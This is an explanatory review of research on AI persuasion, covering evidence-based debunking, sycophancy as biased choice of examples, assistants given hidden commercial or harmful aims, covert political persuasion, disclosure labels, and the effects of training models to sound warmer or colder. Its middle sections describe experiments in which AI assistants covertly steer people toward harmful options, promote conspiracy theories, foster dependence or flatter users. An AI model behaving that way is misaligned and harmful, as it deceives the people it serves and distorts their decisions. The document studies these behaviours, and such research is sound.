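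Assistants can influence people's actions as well as their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. In their final experiment, they gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. An AI instructed to explain what donations achieve raised the average donation by 21 pence over a control group, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But people found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers and reported a stronger emotional response to it, so the result doesn't show that facts alone increased donations.

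Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of factual persuasion, since many people assume believers don't respond to evidence. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with an AI could durably reduce belief in them. *Just the facts* examined which features of these conversations matter, using 1,297 people and eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4.

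The conversations still reduced belief when participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, were told to debate it, or received concise answers. They also reduced belief when the AI offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade, which is the version most like an assistant stripped of rapport. The only version that did not measurably reduce belief was the one in which the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence, using whatever friendliness or rhetorical skill it had left. With roughly 160 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

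Most people who felt persuaded credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, but here their explanation matches the experimental result. The effect also doesn't depend on people believing that machines are neutral. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a further experiment, with 955 people, in which the conversations worked on people who thought the AI was a person.

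Using evidence to reduce a false belief is among the most benign forms of influence, but the same method can also spread false beliefs, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. The standard model lowered belief by 12.9 points out of 100 when arguing against the theory and raised it by 11.9 when arguing for it. OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent this, and a version of the model without them had similar effects.

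People thought the AI that promoted conspiracy theories had better arguments, gave them more new information and was less adversarial than the one that debunked them. They considered both about equally unbiased. In one conversation about the idea that aircraft spray chemicals to control people, the AI cited supposed evidence, but it also acknowledged the participant's emotions and expressed the same outrage. Emotional expression may therefore have contributed to some of the changes in belief. A second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims, corrected the new beliefs and left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

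In the last of their three experiments, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at debunking, with an effect of 11.2 points, but its promotion of conspiracy theories raised belief by only 4.8 points. Part of the reason is that the model did not really argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against the theory instead. The instruction did not address warmth, yet it reduced harmful influence by more than half and left useful influence nearly intact. None of the experiments on tone produced a similar result.

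However, the remaining 4.8 points are a concern. Under this instruction, the claims for conspiracy theories averaged 90 out of 100 for accuracy, and the claims against them averaged 91. The AI could still mislead people by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is known as paltering.

### When factual persuasion becomes manipulation

Giving people good reasons isn't manipulation, even if it changes many minds. Factual persuasion becomes manipulative when it misrepresents the evidence or exploits weaknesses in how people judge evidence.

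False claims are the clearest case, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Users can't be expected to spot them. In the study with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. People who heard more false claims felt they had learned a lot, as did people who heard more true ones.

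The number of claims can also be a problem, even if most of them are true. In a typical conversation in that study, the AI made about 37 claims in 14 minutes. At two minutes per claim, checking them all would take over an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Both of these are compatible with persuasion by good reasons. But people may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. An assistant that padded its answers to exploit this shortcut would be manipulating its users, and we can't tell from the existing data how often the shortcut is responsible.

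Even a few true claims can mislead. Suppose an assistant tells the woman with the restaurant loan that her brother has never missed a rent payment, that his sales rose last year and that his staff is loyal. Every statement could pass a fact-check. But if he has also defaulted on two earlier loans, and the assistant has that information and omits it, it has given her a badly distorted picture. A lawyer in court also selects evidence, but the jury knows which side the lawyer is on and hears from the other side. A user who thinks an assistant is summarizing the evidence doesn't have those protections.

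Telling a model to be rational does not remove psychological shortcuts from its arguments. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) collected texts in which 12 models, all available by 2024, argued emotionally or rationally about topics such as abortion and the death penalty. Four researchers searched 517 of the texts for six of psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence, and counted a principle as present if at least three of them saw it.

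The rational texts relied mainly on authority, such as references to experts, and on social proof (pointing out that other people already agree). The emotional texts also used social proof, along with liking and appeals to people's desire to be consistent. Citing an expert can be a good reason to believe a claim, but "research shows" is a shortcut if the reader can't find out which research. A developer who replaced emotional appeals with rational ones might therefore replace appeals to liking with appeals to authority.

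A word-counting program found more anger in the rational texts and more anxiety and sadness in the emotional ones. The program can't easily distinguish an angry argument from a calm one about an upsetting subject. The researchers also did not test whether any of the texts changed anyone's mind.

### Evidence chosen to agree

Selected evidence is especially hard to notice when it supports what the user already suspects. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes sycophancy as a form of biased sampling, in which an assistant picks examples because they fit the user's stated idea. In the paper's model, this can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly well from the information they receive.

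Suppose that a man thinks there is a 50% chance that his employer is planning layoffs. He tells an assistant that he suspects layoffs are coming, and it replies with three facts: the company has frozen hiring, its profits have fallen and a senior manager has left. He considers each fact twice as likely if layoffs are coming as if they aren't, and treats the three as independent. Each one therefore doubles the odds:

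**1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or odds of 8 to 1, which is a probability of 8 ÷ 9 = 89%**

This would be correct if the assistant had reported the first three relevant facts it found. But suppose it searched only for facts that supported his suspicion, and could have found three at almost any company. He would then have received a similar list whether or not layoffs were coming. Even though every fact on it is accurate, the list is not evidence either way, so his estimate should still be 50%.

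He could partly protect himself by allowing for this possibility, like the man who had been warned that his adviser might be a flatterer.

The general model compares two sources of data. An honest assistant draws each new example *d* from the real world. A sycophantic one draws it from p(*d* | *h\**), the distribution of examples that would be expected if the user's hypothesis, *h\**, were true. In both cases the user applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs:

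**p(*h* | *d*) ∝ p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*)**

The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how well it predicted the example. With an honest assistant, repeated updates bring the user closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths prove that with a sycophantic assistant, an example does not change users' beliefs on average, although each user who keeps receiving examples chosen to fit one hypothesis becomes more certain of it. If a colleague of the man told the same assistant that layoffs seemed unlikely, and got three reassuring facts of equal strength, the colleague would end up thinking layoffs were 11% likely. The average of the man's 89% and the colleague's 11% is still 50%, although each is now confident.

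In the model, users' only mistake is to believe that the assistant chose its examples without regard to their opinion. The model doesn't assume that users prefer to hear that they are right, and it doesn't involve emotion.

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6 and guessed the rule, and then an AI based on GPT-5.1 gave them more examples. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. Many people would guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by 2", and an example like 8-10-12 can't reveal the mistake because it fits both rules. An example like 2-8-14 can reveal it, because it fits only the true rule. The table shows how many people had found the rule after three rounds.

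| How the AI behaved | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave examples that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking, with no instruction about examples | 11.8% |
| Gave examples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Default behavior | 5.9% |

People were five times as likely to find the rule with random examples as with the default AI. Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the default AI, although almost everyone was wrong. With random examples, most people were also wrong, but confidence fell by 56.8 points.

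Some of the difference could come from people giving up. In the random group, 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of people who saw only examples that fitted their guess. Number puzzles also have low stakes, and people may question a convenient answer more carefully when their job or savings depend on it.

In the group that received praise, which is the most relevant to tone, about 12 people found the rule, compared with about 6 in the default group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no sign that praise made the problem worse, and the default AI misled people without being told to flatter them. Removing the praise from such an assistant would not change which examples it chooses. Making it contradict users is not an obvious solution either, since examples chosen to disprove people's guesses helped only about half as many people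 as random examples did. On this evidence, a developer would do better to make the assistant choose examples without regard to what the user believes.

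## Assistants with a hidden goal

In most experiments on AI persuasion, the assistant argues openly for a position. But an assistant can also steer people toward something that benefits someone else while appearing only to help. Suppose the woman deciding about her brother's restaurant uses an assistant whose owner earns commission from a lender. It might reply, "A personal loan would let you help without using your savings. Several lenders approve applications within a day." This reply contains no emotional expression, and she cannot know why it mentions borrowing. It fits the definition of manipulation as hidden influence better than an open argument would, because it exploits her belief that the assistant is working for her.

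### A hidden aim, with and without tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how much an assistant's hidden aim affects people's decisions. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical problems. Half the participants had financial problems (choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop), and the other half had emotional ones (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work).

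The researchers gave each problem four options, one designed to be the best and three to be harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that showed signs of being a scam, one that cost more than the stated budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that would exceed the budget over time. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting without trying to solve the problem, and blaming oneself.

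Participants rated the options on a ten-point scale, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral assistant had instructions to give unbiased help. The hidden-aim assistant's prompt gave it 100 points if the user came to prefer one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. It also had to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality before replying. The tactics assistant had the same instructions plus a list of 11 manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, including flattery, guilt trips, false urgency and made-up evidence.

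The table shows how often people's preferences changed. A move from one harmful option to another also counts as a move to a harmful option.

| Change in preference | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: toward the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
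| Emotional: toward the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim more than doubled harmful changes in the financial problems and more than tripled them in the emotional ones. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant in the financial problems, but its results section and tables both give 28.3%.)

The list of tactics seemed to add nothing. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. If they are right, restricting emotional language may not prevent manipulation. However, the sample was small enough that the tactics could have raised the rate of harmful changes by as much as 11 or 12 percentage points in either kind of problem. That estimate treats each decision as independent, but each person made three, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater.

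The comparison is also weaker evidence about emotion than it seems. The hidden-aim assistant had no list of tactics, but it could still flatter people or play on their fears, and it was told to think about their emotions. The paper reports tactics only for the assistant with the list, so both versions may have been equally emotional. In that case, the trial compared a model that chose its own methods with one that was given a list. To test whether an assistant with a hidden aim needs emotion to influence people, the researchers would have had to forbid emotional expression in one group.

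The assistant's choice of tactics from the list provides a little more evidence. In the emotional problems, about two thirds of its replies used a tactic that works through feelings. Most of these encouraged the user to associate the target option with pleasure ("Just think how happy you'll be"), and others used charm or guilt. Yet people in this group ended up rating the target option at 6.6, compared with 7.2 for those whose assistant had no list. In the financial problems, the assistant relied more on distracting people from drawbacks or explaining them away, and the list seemed to help it slightly, with ratings of 7.6 against 7.0. Neither difference is significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the pattern doesn't suggest that emotional tactics were the effective ones.

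Compared with the neutral assistant, the hidden aim raised the rate of harmful changes by nearly the same amount in the financial problems (33 percentage points) as in the emotional ones (30). People made more harmful changes in the financial problems even after talking to the neutral assistant, perhaps because the best purchase was harder to identify. These results hardly support Sabour and colleagues' suggestion that people were more easily misled about money because they trust AI to be objective about numbers. If that suggestion were right, a flat tone might be especially dangerous in financial advice.

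The problems were hypothetical, and the products had no brand names, so participants had little to rely on besides the descriptions and the assistant. Someone spending their own money might look up reviews or ask a friend.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) studied a wider range of hidden aims with 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. It introduces PUPPET, a taxonomy that separates whether an attempt to influence someone is manipulation from whether it is wrong. Under PUPPET, the first judgment depends on how hidden the influence is, which weaknesses it exploits and how closely it targets the individual. The second depends on whom the influence benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user could reverse the decision, and how much power each side has.

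Roughly half of the 17 tactics in the taxonomy work through emotion, using fear, guilt, flattery or hope. The others exploit limited attention or social pressure. An assistant stripped of emotional expression could still present one option as the default, ask for a small commitment before a large one, or cite Harvard researchers.

In the experiment, participants picked an everyday question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns, and rated the belief again. Some assistants had a harmful hidden incentive, such as to make the user dependent on the assistant, encourage overwork, collect private details, sell sponsored products or promote a worldview. Others had a prosocial version of these incentives, such as to encourage people to seek support offline or point out cheaper products. A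 control group talked to an assistant with no hidden incentive. In each group, some assistants had a profile of the user.

Harmful incentives moved beliefs by 9.7 points in the intended direction without a profile and by 10.4 points with one. Prosocial incentives moved them by −2.8 points without a profile and by −0.4 with one, neither distinguishable from zero. In the control groups, beliefs moved by 3.5 points without a profile and by −0.5 with one.

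Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. But they also give a simpler reason for the difference, which is that many people already agreed with the prosocial statements. Someone who already thinks rest is important can't be persuaded of it much further. The experiment therefore shows that a hidden incentive can shift beliefs by about 10 points in a short conversation, but it doesn't show that harmful aims are inherently more persuasive than good ones.

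The profile included people's personality, moral values, life goals, income and relationship status, but it made no significant difference to how far their beliefs moved. For harmful incentives, given the spread of the answers, the profile could have changed the effect by about −4 to +5 points, so a large benefit from personalization is unlikely in a single conversation. An assistant that has learned about a user over a year might shift beliefs more than one with a questionnaire, but the study did not test this.

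The researchers also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, so even the best model, GPT-4o, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The models also saw the initial rating, which may explain some of their accuracy, because a person who starts at 95 can hardly move up. On average, beliefs moved by 3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted 2.0 and Llama-3.1-70B predicted 6.1, although the abstract says that the models underestimated the changes.

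The existing methods for detecting manipulation that Shen and colleagues tried did worse, and none correlated well with actual changes in belief. Developers who try to make an assistant safer by removing language that looks manipulative could therefore end up with text that looks much better but changes people's beliefs just as much.

The study did not vary tone, but some of its hidden incentives depend more on warmth than others. In one example, a user says they feel alone, and an assistant designed to increase dependence replies, "I can be the one place you come to." It's hard to see how an assistant could make that offer in a flat tone, and the month-long trial of warm and cold models suggests that a cold one would create less attachment. An assistant that collects private data or promotes sponsored products can do so without warmth, through a form or a ranked list.

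### Eight weeks of covert argument

In both experiments, people asked for advice on a question and gave their answer minutes later. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence over eight weeks of chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

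Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were about the same size, the margin of error for the covert effect would be at most roughly 0.09 standard deviations. The true covert effect could therefore be zero or several times the estimate, but it is very probably much smaller than that of the open conversation.

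A chatbot can persuade people even when it hides its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, told a chatbot to persuade people with facts and to conceal that this was its goal, and it shifted attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 in one short conversation. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment probably had less effect because it had fewer chances to argue. People who mostly use a chatbot for recipes and emails rarely mention economic policy, and a chatbot that kept bringing it up would soon reveal its goal. The open conversation was also entirely about the policy and came at the end, so its effect had little time to fade.

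Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to have a political argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, published eight days earlier, Tadepalli (2026) asks why there is no sign of highly persuasive AI working outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it.

 That absence is better evidence about open campaigns than about covert ones, since a covert campaign that worked would be hard to see.

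The result for politics also may not apply to other kinds of advice. Most adults already have some opinion about economic policy and do not have to act on it immediately. Someone who asks an assistant which fitness tracker to buy has raised the topic themselves, has no settled view and is about to decide. An assistant with a hidden commercial aim could influence that decision in a single conversation. The eight-week experiment measured political attitudes, so it does not show how much a covert aim would affect purchases, health decisions or relationships over the same period.

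### Whether users notice

Few people given a manipulative assistant in the 2025 trial seemed to realize that it had a hidden goal. In an open-ended question about their overall impressions, 23 of the 154 (15%) mentioned signs of one, compared with one of the 79 people given the neutral assistant. Sabour and colleagues did not ask directly about ulterior motives, so more people may have had suspicions that they didn't write down. Most still found the manipulative assistants helpful.

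The list of tactics may have made the aim easier to notice. In the financial problems, 11 of the 38 people whose assistant had the tactics mentioned signs of influence, compared with 5 of the 38 whose assistant had only the hidden aim. The difference is not statistically significant, though it fits the research on companion apps, in which people reacted against needy farewells but not against the less emotional "one more thing". In the emotional problems, fewer than 10% of people mentioned influence with either assistant.

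People's trust in an assistant is a poor guide to whether it is honest. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report that people whose AI had argued for a conspiracy theory trusted AI more afterwards than people whose AI had argued against one. Their paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, is an expanded version of their study of conspiracy theories.

Knowing an assistant's goal does help people resist its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned 1,500 UK adults to see no disclosure, a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, or that label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it what position to argue for and to conceal its goal. The label alone made practically no difference, perhaps because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Adding the instructions cut the shift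 in attitudes from about 13 points to 6.3.

People who had read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, although the chatbot and its prompt were the same. How warm an assistant seems therefore depends on what people believe about its motives as well as on its wording.

Half of the effect remained even when people knew exactly what the chatbot was doing, presumably in large part because of the facts it gave. The disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, and a company that hides a commission from its users has little reason to display it in a banner. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires chatbot providers to tell users that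 they are dealing with an AI, but that information made almost no difference in this experiment.

A flat tone might even lower people's guard by making an assistant seem more like a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening, with a partner they believed to be either an AI or a person. An AI wrote the replies in both cases. People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many saw no point in arguing because they assumed the AI wouldn't change its position.

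These experiments varied what people believed about their partner's identity, and the studies of AI labels found that such beliefs had little effect on persuasion. A mechanical style could still discourage people from arguing if it made the assistant seem less open to changing its mind, but this is a guess because the experiments did not vary the partner's tone.

### What a neutral tone could change

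A neutral tone would probably help most against hidden goals that depend on a relationship with the user, such as keeping lonely people talking or persuading them to confide in the assistant. It would do little against a biased recommendation, because the harm comes from which option the assistant promotes and which drawbacks it leaves out. The reply about personal loans at the start of this section, for example, already has a neutral tone.

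The possible cost is that the aim becomes harder to notice. A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter:

**total influence = (share who miss the aim × effect on them) + (share who notice it × effect on them)**

Suppose a hidden aim changes the decisions of 30 in every 100 people who miss it and 15 in every 100 who notice it, since the disclosure roughly halved the effect. Suppose also that 29% of people notice the aim of a warm assistant but only 13% notice that of a flat one. These percentages are the shares of people who mentioned influence in the financial problems with and without the list of tactics, respectively, used here as stand-ins for warm and flat tone. Under these assumptions, the warm assistant changes 0.71 × 30 + 0.29 × 15 = 25.7 decisions per 100 people, and the flat one changes 0.87 × 30 + 0.13 × 15 = 28.1.

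On these assumptions, the flat tone makes the assistant more harmful unless it weakens the assistant's effect on people by about 9%. That figure is fairly small because most people miss the hidden aim in either tone. But the calculation leaves out that someone who notices the aim can warn friends, complain to a regulator or talk to a journalist. If warmth helps even a few users notice it, removing warmth could protect the companies that run manipulative assistants for longer.

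No published experiment appears to have given the same hidden aim to a warm assistant and a flat one. The trial by Sabour and colleagues would be easy to adapt, since its problems and options already exist. The experiment would also need honest assistants in both tones, because people might suspect every warm assistant of having an ulterior motive without being any better at telling which ones were manipulating them.

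## Training an assistant to sound colder

A language model learns its tone in the same training that shapes the rest of its behavior. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant by giving it example replies to imitate (fine-tuning) and by rewarding replies that people or other models prefer (preference training). They can also put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. All of these methods can make an assistant colder, but they can also change its accuracy and how readily it agrees with users.

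### Warm training and wrong answers

The main evidence on these side effects comes from an experiment that made models warmer, reported in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, sampled evenly from six types of request, such as factual questions, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same, and the researchers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models on the warmer replies: GPT-4o, Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small.

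Next, they asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions, which had clear answers and covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in trivia (4.9). The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describe the worst-affected combinations of model and task.

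The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study gives the example of asking models whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models correctly call this a hoax, but a warm model might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

The researchers also gave some questions an extra sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the AI or the stakes. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user deferred to the model. When the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

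Only part of that last figure is extra sycophancy. In the same analysis, warm models made 6.8 points more errors even on plain questions, where the user expressed no belief or emotion. Adding a false belief therefore widened the gap by about 4 points. Some of the extra errors on plain questions may still be a kind of agreement, since a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina hints at an answer.

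On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

It isn't clear why training on warmer replies causes errors when those replies were supposed to keep the same facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths or tell white lies, so models learn from human writing to link warmth with softening. People who rated replies in earlier training may also have rewarded warmth over correctness. And because a model writes one word at a time, with each word depending on the ones before it, opening with "You're so right to trust your instincts" could make it less likely to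 contradict the user later in the reply.

### Cold training and the starting level

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the type of question. Qwen-32B and GPT-4o changed little, while Llama-70B improved somewhat. The cold models made consistently fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

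Ibrahim and colleagues included the cold models to show that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the errors. For someone who wants to make an existing assistant less manipulative, the useful comparison is between the cold models and the originals. The originals were already sycophantic, in that they made more errors when users stated false beliefs. Adding warmth made this worse, but training for coldness mostly left it near its original level.

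Making an assistant warmer can raise agreement, but making it colder probably changes agreement little. A company that recently added warmth might undo some of that increase by removing it, but one that starts with an ordinary assistant probably wouldn't get the same benefit.

The cold replies were also more direct and concise, so Llama-70B's improvement may not have come from the missing emotion. The researchers also trained the cold GPT-4o more gently than the warm one, because its training was prone to sudden instability. The cold model still reached the intended tone, but the gentler training could partly explain its stable results.

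Research on where sycophancy comes from helps explain why so much of it remains when an assistant is trained to sound colder. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages, ranging from base models to finished assistants. Base models rarely dropped a correct answer because a user objected, but every post-trained version did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Something in post-training evidently teaches models to give way, and later training on style doesn't directly target it.

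Warmth may also be only one of several reasons an assistant agrees with users. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguishes agreement out of friendliness and a wish for harmony, agreement that seeks approval through flattery, and agreement that avoids the risk of a dispute. It finds that models represent these differently internally and have enough redundancy to stay sycophantic when researchers intervene. Making an assistant less friendly would not necessarily change its tendency to avoid disputes.

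### Whether warmth caused the errors

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the *Nature* study's conclusion. They argue that fine-tuning on chat conversations of any tone can make a model worse at factual questions, because the conversations are so different from the tests. They put together a larger set of 15,870 ChatGPT conversations and fine-tuned three small models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost on four tests.

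| Test | Version of replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | Original | −9 | −9 | −3 |
| | Warm | −9 | −6 | −2 |
| Trivia | Original | −2 | −5 | −14 |
| | Warm | −6 | −9 | −5 |
| Medical exam questions | Original | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| | Warm | −3 | −4 | −9 |
| Mathematics | Original | −14 | +1 | −27 |
| | Warm | +2 | −3 | −23 |

The first three tests draw on the same question sets as the *Nature* study. Averaged over these tests and all three models, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the original replies and by 5.9 with the warm ones. So warmth did no measurable extra harm to factual accuracy in these models.

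The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The *Nature* study's cold models were trained on the same conversations as its warm ones and mostly kept their accuracy, so fine-tuning on this kind of material doesn't have to cause errors. But those models were at least four times as large as the ones Shi and colleagues used, and smaller models may be easier to damage. Shi and colleagues also used a training set about ten times as large, and its unedited replies came from old versions of ChatGPT, so some of the losses could come from imitating a weaker model.

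The test format probably mattered too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, while the *Nature* study asked for free-text answers. A model that has to pick A or B can't soften a correction or go along with a false premise. If warmth causes harm through phrasing, multiple-choice tests would miss most of it.

Warmth may also have reduced honesty in the later study. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on 4,803 examples closer to the tests, which largely prevented the losses in accuracy. But with warm replies, all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether they stick to their stated beliefs under pressure. When the tone varied with the task, the changes ranged from an 8-point loss to a 20-point gain. The test has only 125 questions, so the figures for individual models are rough.

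The finding about sad users may not generalize either. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions, the models became more honest under pressure in all six versions. Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six, partly because one model sometimes answered an emotional medical question by referring the user to a crisis service.

Any fine-tuning can have side effects unrelated to tone. To isolate the effect of coldness, a developer needs to compare the colder assistant with one that received the same extra training in the original tone.

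### Colder prompts for newer models

The models in the *Nature* study all date from 2024. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each conversation, another AI played a user who sent five messages and pressed for a particular answer, for example by insisting that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. An AI judge then scored the model on sycophancy and on whether it acknowledged the feelings and circumstances the user had shared.

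With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the 390 conversations designed to test for it. A second prompt instructed them to put accuracy first, use a neutral tone, and follow rules such as not changing a position just because the user insists. Sycophancy fell in every model, from 64.4% to 7.4% in Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% in GPT-6-Astra. This improvement was far larger than the one cold fine-tuning produced in the older models.

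But the prompt changed the tone and the rules together. To separate them, at least roughly, Pulipaka and colleagues gave four of the models a third prompt that kept the main rules but asked for warmth in proportion to the situation. Sycophancy then fell to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.2% in GPT-6-Astra. The share of the improvement that survived the return of warmth is:

**(ordinary prompt − warm prompt with rules) ÷ (ordinary prompt − neutral prompt with rules)**

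The rules seem to account for most of the improvement (39.5 ÷ 57.0, or 69%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 19.2 ÷ 24.3, or 79%, for GPT-6-Astra), and the neutral tone for at most the rest. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rest is still a worthwhile reduction of 17.5 sycophantic conversations in every 100. Tone may not explain all of it, because the warm prompt also contained extra guidance on recognizing what users disclose.

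With the neutral prompt, all eight models failed more often to respond properly to what the user had shared. The increase was significant in five models, and about half of the new failures were serious. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% in the 110 conversations that tested for this. With the warm prompt, no model failed more than twice in 110 conversations. The researchers adjusted that prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it would probably do less well elsewhere.

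Prompts worked much less well on older, smaller models. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, including one that asked for direct answers without emotional language. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and Llama 77%. These rates aren't comparable with those for the newer models because the tests differ, but they show that avoiding emotional language was far from enough to stop these two models from agreeing.

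### Four ways to remove emotional expression

Developers can choose between four main methods, which act at different stages and leave different things behind.

| Method | What it can remove | What it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Most visible warmth, immediately | Habits of agreement, unless the prompt also has rules against them |
| Fine-tuning on cold rewrites | Warmth in the model's default style | Agreement at about its starting level |
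| Preference training | Whatever the scoring method counts as warm or human-like | Warmth that the score misses |
| Editing finished replies | Particular words and phrases | The advice, the choice of evidence and the verdict on the user |

A system prompt is the easiest method to apply and to reverse, and users can reverse it too. It can also change the tone by accident. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave four models a three-sentence prompt about accuracy, three became more dismissive of what users had shared. Two still did when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

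In preference training, a developer shows the model pairs of replies to the same message and marks one as better. A common version, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. If the flat reply is always the better one, training increases this quantity:

**margin = (rise in log-probability of the flat reply) − (rise in log-probability of the warm reply)**

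The rises are measured relative to the model before training. The formula has no term for tone, so if the flat replies are also shorter, contain fewer hedges or contradict users more often, the model can learn those differences too. The developer therefore needs pairs of replies that differ only in emotional expression, which are hard to write.

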